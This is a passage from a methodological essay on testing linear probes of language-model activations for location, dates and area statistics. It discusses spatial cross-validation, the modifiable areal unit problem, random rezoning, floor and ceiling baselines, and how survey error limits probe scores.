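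A model that received only geographic coordinates performed about as well at every distance. Ploton and colleagues then used the satellite and environmental data to predict the coordinates, with a typical error of about 25 km. They concluded that the original model used the data mainly to identify locations, which let it predict biomass from nearby training points. An income probe could succeed in the same way. If a town's activations reveal its location, the probe can assign it the income of neighbouring towns, even if the activations contain nothing about income.

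Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reject this remedy in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. A map's accuracy is its average error over all its locations, many of which may be close to training data. Spatial cross-validation tests only locations far from that data, where predictions tend to be worse. Testing on a random sample of locations from the whole map gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, however strong the autocorrelation.

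They tested this on a biomass map of part of the Amazon, where they could calculate the true error. They drew 500 training samples under each of three designs. Random folds gave nearly unbiased estimates of the error when the samples were evenly spaced or randomly placed, but underestimated it when they were clustered. Spatial folds overestimated the error under all three designs.

The two sides partly agree. Roberts and colleagues had already warned that blocks can exaggerate a model's error by forcing it to extrapolate, and Wadoux and colleagues accept that random folds fail for clustered data. Several of the Wadoux group returned to that problem in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022).

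Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables and the challenge of assessing them*, propose that test folds should resemble the predictions the model will have to make. They add that this is impossible if the data come from only a few clusters, because those clusters contain too little independent information about long distances.

In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated the Amazon simulation with more sampling designs. They included folds in which the distances between test and training points match the distances over which the finished map must predict. These folds gave reliable estimates except when the model had to predict for an entirely new region. In that case, every form of cross-validation, including spatial blocks, overestimated the model's performance.

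Whether to test a probe on a random split or on held-out regions or periods depends on the claim. The R² of 0.911 for world places, obtained appropriately from a random split, is a fair estimate of how well the probe would place another name from the same list. Wu and colleagues similarly replaced an existing benchmark's country-based splits with a random one because they wanted to compare methods across the globe. But researchers usually train a probe to learn what the activations contain, not to get the coordinates of more places. Linnenbrink and colleagues do not cover models built for explanation, but they note that such models probably need tests that force extrapolation. The critics' objection to blocks is therefore weaker for probes, although it is a good reason not to treat a held-out-country score as the probe's accuracy on ordinary names.

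### What a failed test shows

A poor score on a withheld country shows that the probe extrapolates badly, but the activations may still contain information about the variable.

The probe may have weighted the wrong features. As in the earlier two-signal example, a pooled probe relies mostly on signals that separate countries, and these may be useless in a country absent from its training data, even if the activations also contain a good local signal.

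The conversion to human units, such as degrees of latitude, may also fail. If the probe puts every place in Norway exactly 30 degrees too far south, the correlation within Norway is 1 but R² is far below zero. Reporting both shows whether the probe shifted the whole country or got the relative positions of its places wrong.

Finally, the relationship may not be linear across the whole range. With longitude, for example, 170° east and 170° west are 20 degrees apart on the globe but 340 apart as numbers. A linear probe that has to extrapolate across the Pacific could therefore fail even if the model represents the globe well.

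To narrow down the cause, the researcher can train a new probe on some of the Norwegian places and test it on the others. If it orders them well, the activations contain local information that the first probe could not use. If adding a constant estimated from a handful of Norwegian examples corrects the original probe's predictions, the failure was mostly in how that probe converted activations into values. If neither works, it becomes more likely that the activations lack the information, though a nonlinear probe might still find some.

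Success also needs careful interpretation because places have labels at several levels. If Norway is withheld from training, country and continent labels give every Norwegian place the same prediction, so they cannot put those places in the right order. If the probe orders them correctly, the activations must contain finer information, such as a latitude feature or labels like "Arctic" that apply across several countries.

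### A random split inside Los Angeles and London

*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, the November 2026 study, uses both kinds of split. It fine-tuned three open models on descriptions from Airbnb listings, such as "five-minute walk from the beach", and each listing's location. It divided each city into a grid and withheld a fifth of the cells. The cells were roughly half a kilometre wide in Los Angeles and over a kilometre wide in London.

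In the main test, the models described a location. The scores below are for Qwen3.5-9B in Los Angeles and measure how closely a description matched the real one in meaning. A description drawn at random from the training data scored 0.441 on the locations used for training.

| How the model received the location | Locations used for training | Withheld cells |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the grid cell | 0.559 | 0.493 |
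| Coordinates written as text | 0.562 | 0.535 |
| Continuous numerical encoding | 0.554 | 0.543 |
| No model: descriptions from the four nearest training locations | | 0.521 |

The cell labels behave like the country labels in Gurnee and Tegmark's objection. They work almost as well as coordinates on cells seen in training, but on withheld cells the model does worse than copying the neighbours. Scores on training locations alone would not have shown this. Even the withheld cells are a fairly mild test, since on average more than six of the eight cells around each one are in the training set.

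The test of the study's latitude and longitude probes is much easier. The study reports lower probe errors for fine-tuned models than for the originals, but the probe training and test sets were random splits of the descriptions from the training cells, repeated five times. One listing can yield half a dozen descriptions with identical coordinates, so a probe can be trained on one and tested on another. These descriptions, paired with their locations, had also been used to fine-tune the language models.

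The probe results therefore show that locations are easier to recover from the hidden states after fine-tuning when the descriptions are of places the models have already seen. They don't test whether a probe could locate a description from an unfamiliar part of the city. The spread over five random splits doesn't test this either, because every split has the same overlap. The withheld cells already provide the data for a better test, with 46,449 descriptions in Los Angeles and 42,672 in London that neither the models nor the probes have seen.

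## Repeating the analysis at other scales and with other boundaries

Holding out whole regions tests a probe on unfamiliar places, but the score still depends on the units the researcher chose. The score for counties might differ from the score for states, or for fifty areas drawn without regard to official borders. Researchers can check this directly by regrouping the same data many times and recomputing the score each time, as geographers have done with census figures since the 1930s.

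### The classic experiments

In 1934 Gehlke and Biehl correlated juvenile delinquency with monthly rents across 252 census tracts in Cleveland, then merged the tracts into fewer, larger areas and repeated the calculation. Manley (2006), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Phenomenon*, reproduces their results, some of which appear below.

| Number of areas | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 252 | −0.502 |
| 200 | −0.569 |
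| 150 | −0.606 |
| 100 | −0.667 |
| 50 | −0.685 |
| 25 | −0.763 |

Rent accounts for about 25% of the variance in delinquency across the tracts and 58% across the 25 largest areas. The steady rise suggests that merged tracts had something relevant in common, but a single grouping at each level is weak evidence. If Gehlke and Biehl had sorted the tracts into 25 groups at random, about 95% of the possible correlations would have fallen between −0.13 and −0.75, by Fisher's approximation. Their correlation of −0.763 is just outside that range. The correlation also changed when they merged random coin tosses, as we would expect from chance when few units remain.

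In 1964, Blalock compared random and non-random grouping using the percentage of non-white residents in an area and the gap between white and non-white incomes. The two variables had a correlation of 0.54 before grouping. Manley gives the correlations after four kinds of grouping.

| Grouping | 75 units | 30 units | 15 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
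| By similar percentage of non-white residents | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| By similar income gap | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| By proximity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Grouping areas by either variable pushes the correlation towards 1, for the same reason as in the binned plots. Grouping by proximity does the same, but more weakly, because neighbouring areas tend to be alike. The random groups show no trend. But with ten units, random grouping could easily produce anything from −0.14 to 0.87, so neither the 0.26 nor the 0.81 in the last column means much on its own. Separating the effect of proximity from chance requires many groupings of each kind.

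In 1979, Openshaw and Taylor grouped the 99 counties of Iowa into larger areas in thousands of different ways. Across the counties, the Republican share of the 1968 presidential vote and the share of residents over 65 had a correlation of 0.3466. They first merged the counties into six areas in several plausible ways, including congressional districts proposed by each party and a division by urban and rural type. Then they had a computer generate random groupings at a series of scales, some made of adjoining counties and some not.

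They also searched for the most extreme correlations that redrawing could produce. With 72 zones, they found correlations from −0.579 to 0.927, even though at least 45 of those zones must still be single counties. The range can be this wide because someone who wants a particular result can merge 28 counties that contradict it into one zone, where they count as a single data point, and leave the other 71 alone. Ordinary boundaries will rarely produce correlations close to these extremes.

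Fotheringham and Wong (1991), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Multivariate Statistical Analysis*, extended the experiments to regressions with several predictors. In one, they predicted average family income from census characteristics. As they merged areas, the coefficients for elderly residents and blue-collar workers became more negative, while those for homeowners and Black residents became less negative. They called the problem "essentially unpredictable" in such models and considered it much worse than in simple correlations. Each coefficient depends on how all the predictors vary together, so new boundaries can change every coefficient at once.

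A probe is a regression with thousands of predictors, so this result is a reason not to compare a probe's weights at two scales. It is less of a concern for the probe's score, because when predictors overlap heavily, weight can shift between them while the predictions barely change.

### How often a result survives a change of units

Lee and colleagues estimated how often a regression result holds under a second set of units. They filled each cell of a 100-by-100 grid with random values for three variables, merged the cells into square units of 4 to 100 cells, and shifted the unit borders one cell east or south. They then checked whether both groupings in a pair gave a statistically significant association between two of the variables.

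Of the 80 pairs with shifted borders, 8 disagreed when every value was equally likely, and 28 disagreed when some values were more likely than others. Changing the size of the units produced 4 disagreements in 15 pairs in both cases. All the disagreements were about significance. Two sets of units can therefore disagree even when the borders move by a single cell, but a tiny change in an estimate can move it across the significance threshold, so these rates don't measure how much a probe's score would change.

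Published findings can also change with the choice of regions. An earlier study, using small statistical regions, linked support for Brexit to competition from imports. Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with the next larger regions, which other researchers commonly use. In some models, import competition was no longer significantly associated with support for Brexit, and recent immigration had a significant negative association with it. Lee and colleagues also reviewed five years of articles in two leading political science journals. They could name a plausible alternative unit for 112 of the 238 articles that used spatial units, but only 14 articles had tested one.

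Their main advice is to justify the unit before running any checks. If the theory is that drug violence in Mexico depends on which party controls the municipal government, the municipality is the right unit and results for other areas are irrelevant. If the theory is that income inequality causes the violence, it doesn't determine the unit, because inequality exists in any area with more than one household. Smaller units aren't automatically better, because dividing an area below the level at which the cause operates adds data points that aren't independent. When several units remain plausible, the researcher should repeat the analysis with each. A single repetition is most informative when few units are plausible, because a long list leaves many others with which the result could fail.

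For probes, the wording of the claim sometimes determines the unit of analysis. If a researcher prompts a model with county names and claims that it can estimate county unemployment, the county is the right unit. If the claim is that the model knows about "regional" differences in unemployment, dozens of groupings would fit, so the claim needs the fuller test below.

### A procedure for probe scores

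1. Fix the finest usable unit, meaning the smallest one that has both a true value and a prediction from a probe that did not train on it. For the economic statistics that Buckmann and colleagues studied, this is the county. Keep the counts behind any rate, because the unemployment rate of a merged area is its total unemployed divided by its total labour force, not the plain average of its counties' rates.
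2. Choose a series of levels, such as 1,000, 300, 100 and 49 zones for the counties of the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. The last level matches the number of official units.
3. Draw perhaps 1,000 random zonings at each level, in which every zone is one connected area. Openshaw published a simple method in 1977. Pick as many random counties as there should be zones, then repeatedly choose one of the growing zones at random and attach a random unassigned neighbour, until no counties are left. To nest the levels, build each one by merging the zones of the level below. Islands need an assigned neighbour.
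4. Average the true values and the predictions within each zone, using the same weights for both, and recompute the score.
5. Run the shuffling control described earlier, which ignores location, with groups of the same sizes.
6. Plot the scores at each level against the number of units, and mark the score for the official boundaries.

The eight towns from the first section can be grouped into pairs of immediate neighbours in only five ways. The correlations between true and predicted income under these groupings are 1.00, 0.60, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.00.

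| Pairs allowed | Number of groupings | Average r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate neighbours only | 5 | 0.52 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Any two towns | 105 | 0.33 | −1.00 to 1.00 |

The average in the bottom row leaves out ten groupings whose correlation is undefined because all four pairs have the same true or predicted average. This average equals the correlation across single towns, as expected from the earlier result on random groups. The difference between 0.33 and 0.52 is the effect of grouping neighbours. If the official provinces paired each northern town with the one below it, a study of provinces would report a correlation of 1.00, the highest possible.

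With real data, the position of the official score within the distribution helps show whether the state borders matter. Suppose the score for the 48 states and Washington, D.C. is 0.85, scores for the random connected zonings mostly fall between 0.75 and 0.90, and those for the shuffled groups centre on 0.50. Then averaging neighbouring counties raises the score, and the state borders have no special role. If the scores for the random zonings mostly fall between 0.55 and 0.70 instead, the state borders matter. The model may have learned facts about states and applied them to their counties, or states may differ in ways that arbitrary areas do not, for example in their labour laws. Such a gap is a reason to calculate the correlation within states.

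Official units also usually vary more in size than random zones. Texas, for example, has 254 counties, while Delaware has three. It therefore helps to check that the random zones have a similar range of sizes before drawing strong conclusions from a gap.

A narrow spread of scores across zonings shows that the choice of boundaries matters little. Because every zoning reuses the same counties and predictions, the spread is not a confidence interval and doesn't show how well the probe would do on new counties. Resampling whole groups, as in the previous section, addresses the uncertainty about new counties.

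Manley objects to treating the effect as a nuisance to remove, and prefers "phenomenon" to "problem" because a change with scale carries information about how the data are organised. On this view, the plot is itself a result. If a probe's score climbs steeply between 1,000 and 300 zones and then levels off, most of what the predictions share with the truth probably varies over areas about the size of those zones.

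### Choosing the units in advance

A researcher who can regroup data at will can report whichever grouping gives the strongest correlation. In the earlier example, the correlation across 1,000 towns was 0.20. If a researcher tries 20 random groupings of those towns, each with 20 groups of 50, and reports only the highest correlation, it will typically be about 0.58.

To prevent this, researchers should write down the levels, the number of zonings, the weights, the score and the official boundaries before computing any grouped result, then report all of them. Publishing the predictions and true values for the finest unit is even better, because anyone can then try other boundaries without running the model.

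### Averaging predictions and averaging activations

Census figures can be added up in only one sensible way, but a researcher using a probe can either predict the value for each county and average the predictions, or average the counties' activations and make one prediction from that average.

With a fixed linear probe, the two give the same answer. If the prediction for county *i* is w·aᵢ + b, where aᵢ is its vector of activations, then the average over *n* counties is

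(1/n) Σ(w·aᵢ + b) = w·ā + b

The right-hand side is the prediction from the average activation ā. The equality also holds for weighted averages if the weights add up to 1 and are the same on both sides. Because of this equality, the procedure above takes little compute, since a researcher can store one number per county and regroup those numbers thousands of times.

Several common choices break the equality:

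- Refitting the probe. A probe trained on averaged activations has different weights. For 49 zones and 4,096 activations, it must choose thousands of weights from fewer than fifty examples, so the penalty on large weights largely determines the result. Its score answers another question, which is whether average activations can predict the averages of new zones.
- A nonlinear probe. If a probe squares a single activation, counties with activations of 1 and 3 have an average prediction of 5, but their average activation gives 4.
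- A transformed target. Probes for income often predict its logarithm. Averaging the logarithms for towns with incomes of 20,000 and 80,000 and converting back gives 40,000, although the average income is 50,000.
- Rescaling each vector separately. Dividing every county's activations by their own length before averaging gives counties with long vectors less influence than they would otherwise have.

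With five-fold cross-validation, five different probes produce the predictions, so averaging over a zone whose counties fall into several folds combines predictions from different probes. This is still legitimate because each county's prediction comes from a probe that was not trained on that county, but no single probe applied to the zone's average activation would reproduce the result.

Language models raise a further difficulty that census data do not, because a model's activations for a state's name are not the average of its activations for the state's counties. When a researcher prompts the model with "Texas", it computes a new vector for that name, shaped by training text about Texas as a state, including its governor and history. Averaging the vectors for the 254 counties may produce a vector that the model never produces for any input.

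There are therefore at least three estimates for Texas: the average of the county predictions, the county probe's prediction from the activations for "Texas", and the prediction of a probe trained on the names of other states. If they disagree, the cause may be the different inputs the model received rather than the scale effect. The first estimate is the right one for testing how averaging affects a score. The others test whether the model represents the state as an entity. Only the first is available for random zones, because they have no names.

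### Time bins

Dates can be regrouped as easily as places. A researcher chooses how wide the bins are, where the first one starts and how long a period to cover. Geographers call the difficulty these choices create the modifiable temporal unit problem.

Changing only where the bins start can change the result. Suppose unemployment follows a four-year cycle, with two high years followed by two low ones, and a probe predicts every year correctly. Two-year bins that start with the first high year preserve the cycle and give a correlation of 1. Bins that start a year later each combine a high year with a low one, so all the averages are equal and the correlation is undefined.

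In the 1980s, an analysis for the Scottish health service found unusually many cases of childhood leukaemia near the Dounreay nuclear plant. Critics at a public inquiry objected that the analysis used arbitrary distances and periods, and that other choices could make a cluster disappear. Their objection did not show that the excess was an accident, but the original analysis could not rule that out.

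Regrouping is simpler for time than for space, because a connected zone is an unbroken run of years. There are only ten ways to divide a timeline into ten-year bins, one for each possible starting year, so a researcher can compute all ten scores. If the bins can differ in width, there are about 120 million ways to cut seventy years into seven periods, and scoring a random sample of them is enough.

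This test is useful for quantities that change over time, such as a country's inflation rate. It shows little when the target is the date itself, as in the probes for release dates and years of death. Averaging songs by decade, for example, groups them by the value being predicted, which inflates the correlation just as binned plots do.

Labels for individual years can also be averages over several years. Gong, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space*, predicted neighbourhood statistics in six American metropolitan areas for each year from 2020 to 2023 and found that accuracy hardly changed. But the income and commuting figures come from a survey that reports five-year averages, so the figures for 2022 and 2023 share four of their five years of data. This overlap would have produced some of the stability whatever the embeddings contained,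 and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it probably hides real changes from year to year.

### A population model that loses its lead at county level

*Geospatial foundation-model embeddings improve population estimation unevenly across space and scale* (Zhang, Cleary and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare comparison of place embeddings at two scales. The study tested embeddings from Google's Population Dynamics Foundation Model, which describes each place with 330 numbers learned from search trends, maps, activity levels, weather and air quality. It used them to predict each area's share of the national population, and compared the embeddings with 23 standard measurements such as night-time light, building volume and road access.

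In the United States, the embeddings were better for postal areas but worse for counties. The postal-area figures come from a random forest, a nonlinear predictor that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Unit | Groups held out | Median R², embeddings | Median R², standard measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal areas | Random sets of counties | 0.758 | 0.673 |
| Counties | One state at a time | 0.658 | 0.754 |

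Zhang and colleagues conclude that the embeddings are tied to the scale at which Google produced them and do not transfer well to larger areas. The reversal is large and also appears in a second measure of error, but the test changed along with the unit of analysis.

For postal areas, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random splits, training on about 70% of the counties and testing on the postal areas in the rest. Most test areas therefore had training data from elsewhere in their own state. For counties, they withheld an entire state. They also calculated R² separately for each state and took the median, so the county scores, unlike the postal scores, exclude differences between states. Withholding a state and scoring each state separately would both normally make a test harder.

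Both sets of predictors faced the same tests, so the harder test can't explain why the standard measurements improved, but it might explain why the embeddings got worse. Search habits and weather vary by region, so a relationship learned in some states may fail in others, while the link between buildings and people probably varies less. Predicting postal areas in withheld states and counties from random splits would help separate the effect of the unit of aggregation from that of the harder test. If the embeddings also lost their lead for postal areas in withheld states, the unit would not be the main cause.

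How postal areas are combined into counties may also matter. Zhang and colleagues do not say how they combined the embeddings, although they warn that simple aggregation may lose information. If they averaged them, they removed information about how many postal areas each county contains. Two counties could be made up of identical postal areas, ten in one and a hundred in the other. Their average embeddings would be the same, but one would have ten times the population of the other. Building volume avoids this problem because it can be summed. A fairer test would predict the population of every postal area and sum the predictions for each county, which would keep the embeddings at their original scale.

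The result therefore shows that these embeddings, combined in this way, do worse than standard measurements at predicting counties in unfamiliar states. It is weaker evidence that the embeddings contain less information about counties. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison in Brazil or Nigeria, where merging would have left too few areas.

### How satellite studies choose their units

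Satellite models produce an embedding for each small square of the Earth's surface, so researchers have to combine the embeddings of many squares to represent a census area. In *Geospatial Foundation Models Capture Health-Relevant Dimensions of Place*, Hendrix, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 82,646 American census tracts, using embeddings from four families of models to predict 40 measures of health and health behaviour. The table compares their choices with those of the two studies above.

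| | Units | How embeddings reach the unit | Test data | Other units tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Postal areas in the US | Supplied for each postal area | Random sets of counties | Counties, with a different test |
| Hendrix and colleagues | Census tracts | Mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the squares | Ten withheld states | None |
| Gong and colleagues | Block groups, but tracts for health | Squares combined within each unit | Random 20% of units | None |

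Hendrix and colleagues give the predictor each tract's land and water area, citing the modifiable areal unit problem. This lets the predictor adjust for size, but it does not test whether the results depend on the boundaries. It also gives the predictor information that is not in the images. Tracts have about 4,000 residents on average, and most are close to that, so a tract's land area is a good guide to its population density. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from census officials having drawn smaller tracts in crowded places, and testing a predictor given only the areas would show how much.

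The reported average R² also rose from 0.31 in the smallest tenth of tracts to 0.39 in the largest tenth. These groups cover different places, so the rise can't be attributed to scale alone. Small tracts are mostly urban and large ones mostly rural, and the spread of the health measures may also differ between them. To measure the effect of scale, a researcher would have to merge the small urban tracts into larger areas and score the same places again.

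Gong and colleagues used different areal units for different topics. With the best of three sets of embeddings, the average R² was 0.59 for health, 0.48 for travel, 0.44 for income and 0.42 for crime. They attribute the good results for health to its connection with the built environment, but health was also the only topic for which they used tracts. A tract usually contains several block groups, and larger units often produce higher scores. Merging the income, travel and crime data into tracts would allow all four topics to be compared at the same scale. Gong and colleagues list the areal unit problem as a limitation but don't test for it.

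### Applying the test to language models

No published study appears to have applied random rezoning to probes of a language model. The test would take only seconds, because it regroups stored predictions and doesn't require running the model again. Many probing studies score single entities without averaging them, so researchers may have seen no reason to try it.

The economic probes of Buckmann and colleagues would suit the test well. Counties have known borders and neighbours, and a researcher can merge them into labour markets, states or arbitrary areas. If a probe for unemployment scored 0.9 across states but only 0.6 across random zones of similar size, a researcher could reasonably suspect that the probe relies on knowledge of states.

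Repeating the analysis with other zones is a poor test of probes for coordinates. Any connected zone contains places with similar latitudes and longitudes, so averaging within zones, like averaging songs by decade, groups items by the values the probe is meant to predict. Correlations within countries and accuracy on countries withheld from training test these probes more stringently.

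## Setting a baseline and an upper limit at each scale

Suppose a probe for average income has an R² of 0.85 across states and 0.60 across counties. Three things other than what the model encodes change between states and counties, and any of them could lower the score. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the model encodes less about counties than about states.

- The clues in the input. A name like "Iowa's Dallas County" gives away the state. This helps a probe compare counties across the country, but not within Iowa.
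- The variance of the target. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Opportunity Atlas*, estimated the average adult household income of children who grew up in low-income families in each American census tract. The standard deviation was about $12,850 across all tracts and $10,420 across tracts in the same county. A probe with a typical error of $6,000 would have an R² of 0.78 in the first comparison and 0.67 in the second.
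- The noise in the labels. Published figures for small areas often come from small survey samples, so even a perfect prediction of the true value would not match them exactly.

To compare scores across scales, a researcher needs to know, at each scale, the score that simple clues can reach without the model and the highest score that the input and the labels allow.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

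Garg calls these reference points the floor and the ceiling. For a target T,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

I is everything the model receives as input, and O is a simple description of it, such as the letters in a name. Var(T | O) is the variance of the target T among entities with the same O, and E averages over entities. The floor is therefore the R² of the best possible predictor that uses only O, and the ceiling is the R² of the best possible predictor that uses all of I. Researchers usually have to estimate both by training predictors and scoring them on held-out entities.

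The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom. The normalised score U is the share of the headroom that a probe recovers:

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 1 means that the probe does as well as the full input allows, and a U of 0 means that it does only as well as the simple clues. A probe can also score below this floor, which makes U negative.

A probe score cannot show what a model has learned beyond the simple clues if there is no gap between the baseline and the upper limit. This can happen because the baseline is too high, for example when every name includes a state and the target hardly varies within states. It can also happen because the input or the labels are too noisy to support a prediction better than the baseline.

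Garg checked the method on small transformers trained to combine several scientific studies into one estimate, a task for which the floor and ceiling have exact values. The probe's target was the total precision of the studies, which depends partly on a hidden quantity that the model has to infer. When Garg switched to noisier studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the probe's R² fell because the data were less informative rather than because the representation was worse.

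### Spelling as a floor for place names

Garg then computed floors for the Llama-2 probes of Gurnee and Tegmark. For each name, Garg counted every run of two to four characters and trained linear and nonlinear predictors to estimate the location or date from these counts alone. The predictors used the same training and test names as the original probes. Such a predictor might learn that places with "heim" in their names tend to be in Germany, but its only information about a place is the spelling of the name.

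| Dataset | Probe R², 7B / 70B | Spelling floor (95% interval) | U, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.61 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| United States places | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.46 (0.44 to 0.48) | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.22 / 0.36 | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.37) | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.60 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.28) | 0.75 / 0.86 |
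| News headlines | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.45 (0.43 to 0.47) | 0.21 / 0.54 |

For the United States, for example, the 70-billion-parameter model's probe has an R² of 0.864, and the floor is 0.46. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, so the headroom is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54. The probe exceeds the floor by 0.404, so U is 0.404/0.54 = 0.75.

At the two larger scales, the probes recover 63% to 77% of the headroom, so the activations contain most of what spelling leaves unexplained. From the world to the United States, the larger model's R² falls by 0.05, but its U, which accounts for the floors, falls by only 0.02, so much of the drop in R² reflects weaker clues in the American names. The smaller model's U still falls from 0.70 to 0.63.

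In New York, the larger model's score lies within the floor's interval and the smaller model's score lies below it. Using the two ends of that interval as the floor gives the larger model a U between −0.02 and 0.10. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, which may be enough to produce the score. Because the largest model did best in New York, Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form spatial models of cities. Garg points out that a larger model might also make better use of clues in names.

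The activations may still contain further information about New York. The floor could use nonlinear predictors, while the published probes are linear. The activations might also have lost some of the spelling clues but gained other information. A researcher can test this by training one probe on the spelling counts and the activations together and comparing it with the floor. If the two sources gave unrelated predictions, the combined R² could reach about 0.33 + 0.36 = 0.69. If the activations only repeated the clues in the names, the combined R² would stay close to 0.36.

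The floors also change how the date probes compare. The larger model's raw scores are close, at 0.83 for historical figures and 0.89 for songs, films and books, but its U values are 0.58 and 0.86. The floor for songs, films and books may be low because the split keeps each creator's works together, so spelling clues learned from one creator's titles may not help with another's.

### How the choice of floor and ceiling changes the result

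Setting the ceiling at 1 assumes that a perfect reader could locate every place from its name. Some names fit several places, so the true ceiling is probably lower. If the ceiling were 0.97 for the world places, the larger model's U would rise from 0.77 to 0.84. But the floor may also be too low, since a better predictor might extract more from the spelling. With a floor of 0.70 and a ceiling of 1, U would fall to 0.70. Because correcting one error would raise U and correcting the other would lower it, Garg treats these values as approximate. The New York result depends less on the ceiling because it comes from comparing the probe directly with the floor.

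The choice of clues can matter even more, as Garg found for Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs, and a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. A linear probe predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.74. Garg compared this accuracy with three baselines, each using more information than the last.

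| Information available to the floor | Floor accuracy | U of the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| The above, plus information about the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| The above, plus who last placed a disc on the square, ignoring flips | 0.80 | −0.30 |

The same probe closes a third of the gap between the first baseline and the upper limit, but it scores below the third baseline. Only the comparison with the third baseline tests whether the probe reveals anything about flips. With the labels changed from black and white to "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.99 and closed 92% of the gap between the fullest baseline and the upper limit.

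For places, a similar series could run from explicit labels such as "Iowa's" to all letter combinations and then to the static word vectors that Barenholtz used as a baseline. With the Wikipedia entity vectors as the floor, Llama-2-7B would recover only about half of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. But those vectors contain knowledge from outside the name, so this floor tests whether the model adds anything to word associations rather than to spelling. Garg recommends choosing the floor, the ceiling and the target before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several floors if no single one is clearly right.

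U becomes unstable when the headroom is very small. Garg examined probes that predict a user's age from a chat model's activations. Predicting age from the wording of the conversation alone gave an accuracy of 0.98. Two published probes reached 0.98 and 0.96, but their values of U were 0.11 and −0.78. Comparing the raw scores is better in such cases.

Other recent studies compare probes with simple text baselines. *Represented but misread* (2026) used four when probing models for information about a text's authorship: combinations of characters, combinations of words, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length, and the average of the model's input token vectors. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 queries with misleading surface cues to test probes for the capabilities a query requires. The probes were right 79% of the time on the targeted part of the classification, compared with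 about 62% for the stronger text baselines. A similar test for places could use names such as New Braunfels, which looks German but belongs to a town in Texas.

### How survey error lowers the ceiling

A town's coordinates are known almost exactly, but its poverty rate is usually estimated from a survey. The American Community Survey is the main source of such figures for small areas in the United States. Spielman and Folch (2015), in *Reducing Uncertainty in the American Community Survey through Data-Driven Regionalization*, report an average of only 135 completed surveys per census tract over the five years from 2007 to 2011. In one Brooklyn tract, an estimated 169 children under five were in poverty, with a margin of error of 174.

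Published margins of error are enough for a rough calculation of the ceiling. For tract poverty rates from 2008 to 2012, the National Research Council's *Realizing the Potential of the American Community Survey* (2015) gives a median margin of 5.8 percentage points. The margins are 90% intervals, so the standard error is 5.8/1.645 = 3.5 points, and the variance of the error is 12.4. If the true rates have a variance of V and the errors are independent of them, then a perfect prediction of the true rates would score

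highest R² = V / (V + 12.4)

against the published rates. The highest correlation is the square root of this. The standard deviations below are assumptions chosen to show how the limit changes.

| Standard deviation of true poverty rates | Highest R² | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 8 points | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 4 points | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 2 points | 0.24 | 0.49 |

Sampling error hardly matters when a study compares very different places, but it can account for most of the measured differences between similar neighbourhoods. The limits in the table are probably somewhat too high, because some tracts have much larger margins of error than the median.

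Suppose a probe's predictions correlate at 0.80 with the true poverty rates of both tracts and larger areas, and that the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points at both scales. Across tracts, the predictions' correlation with the published rates is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. If each larger area combines 25 tracts of equal size, the error variance falls to 12.4/25 = 0.5 and the correlation rises to 0.79. A researcher comparing these scores might conclude that the model encodes poverty much less well for tracts, although the probe is equally accurate at both scales.

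The normalised score, U, also depends on the ceiling. If the tract probe has an R² of 0.36 and the floor is 0.16, a ceiling of 1 gives a U of 0.20/0.84 = 0.24. With the ceiling of 0.56 from the table, U is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50.

The survey publishes a margin for every estimate, so researchers can often do better than using a single median margin. In *Modeling Community Health with Areal Data*, Donegan, Chun and Griffith (2021) used the individual standard errors for 296 tracts in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, to estimate how much the true values vary. The last two columns follow from their results.

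| Statistic | Standard deviation, published values | Standard deviation, estimated true values | Highest R² | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage with health insurance | 5.67 | 4.59 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Logarithm of median household income | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

If a probe scored better on income than on insurance in these tracts, the difference might come from noise in the labels. Noise is often a smaller problem at county level. Donegan and colleagues examined an index of how far a county's households are concentrated at high or low incomes, and found that its median standard error was only 0.17 times the typical deviation between counties. They also found that data tend to be less reliable in poorer areas and in areas where most residents are Black, Hispanic or American Indian. A probe could therefore score worse in those areas even if its predictions were equally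 good.

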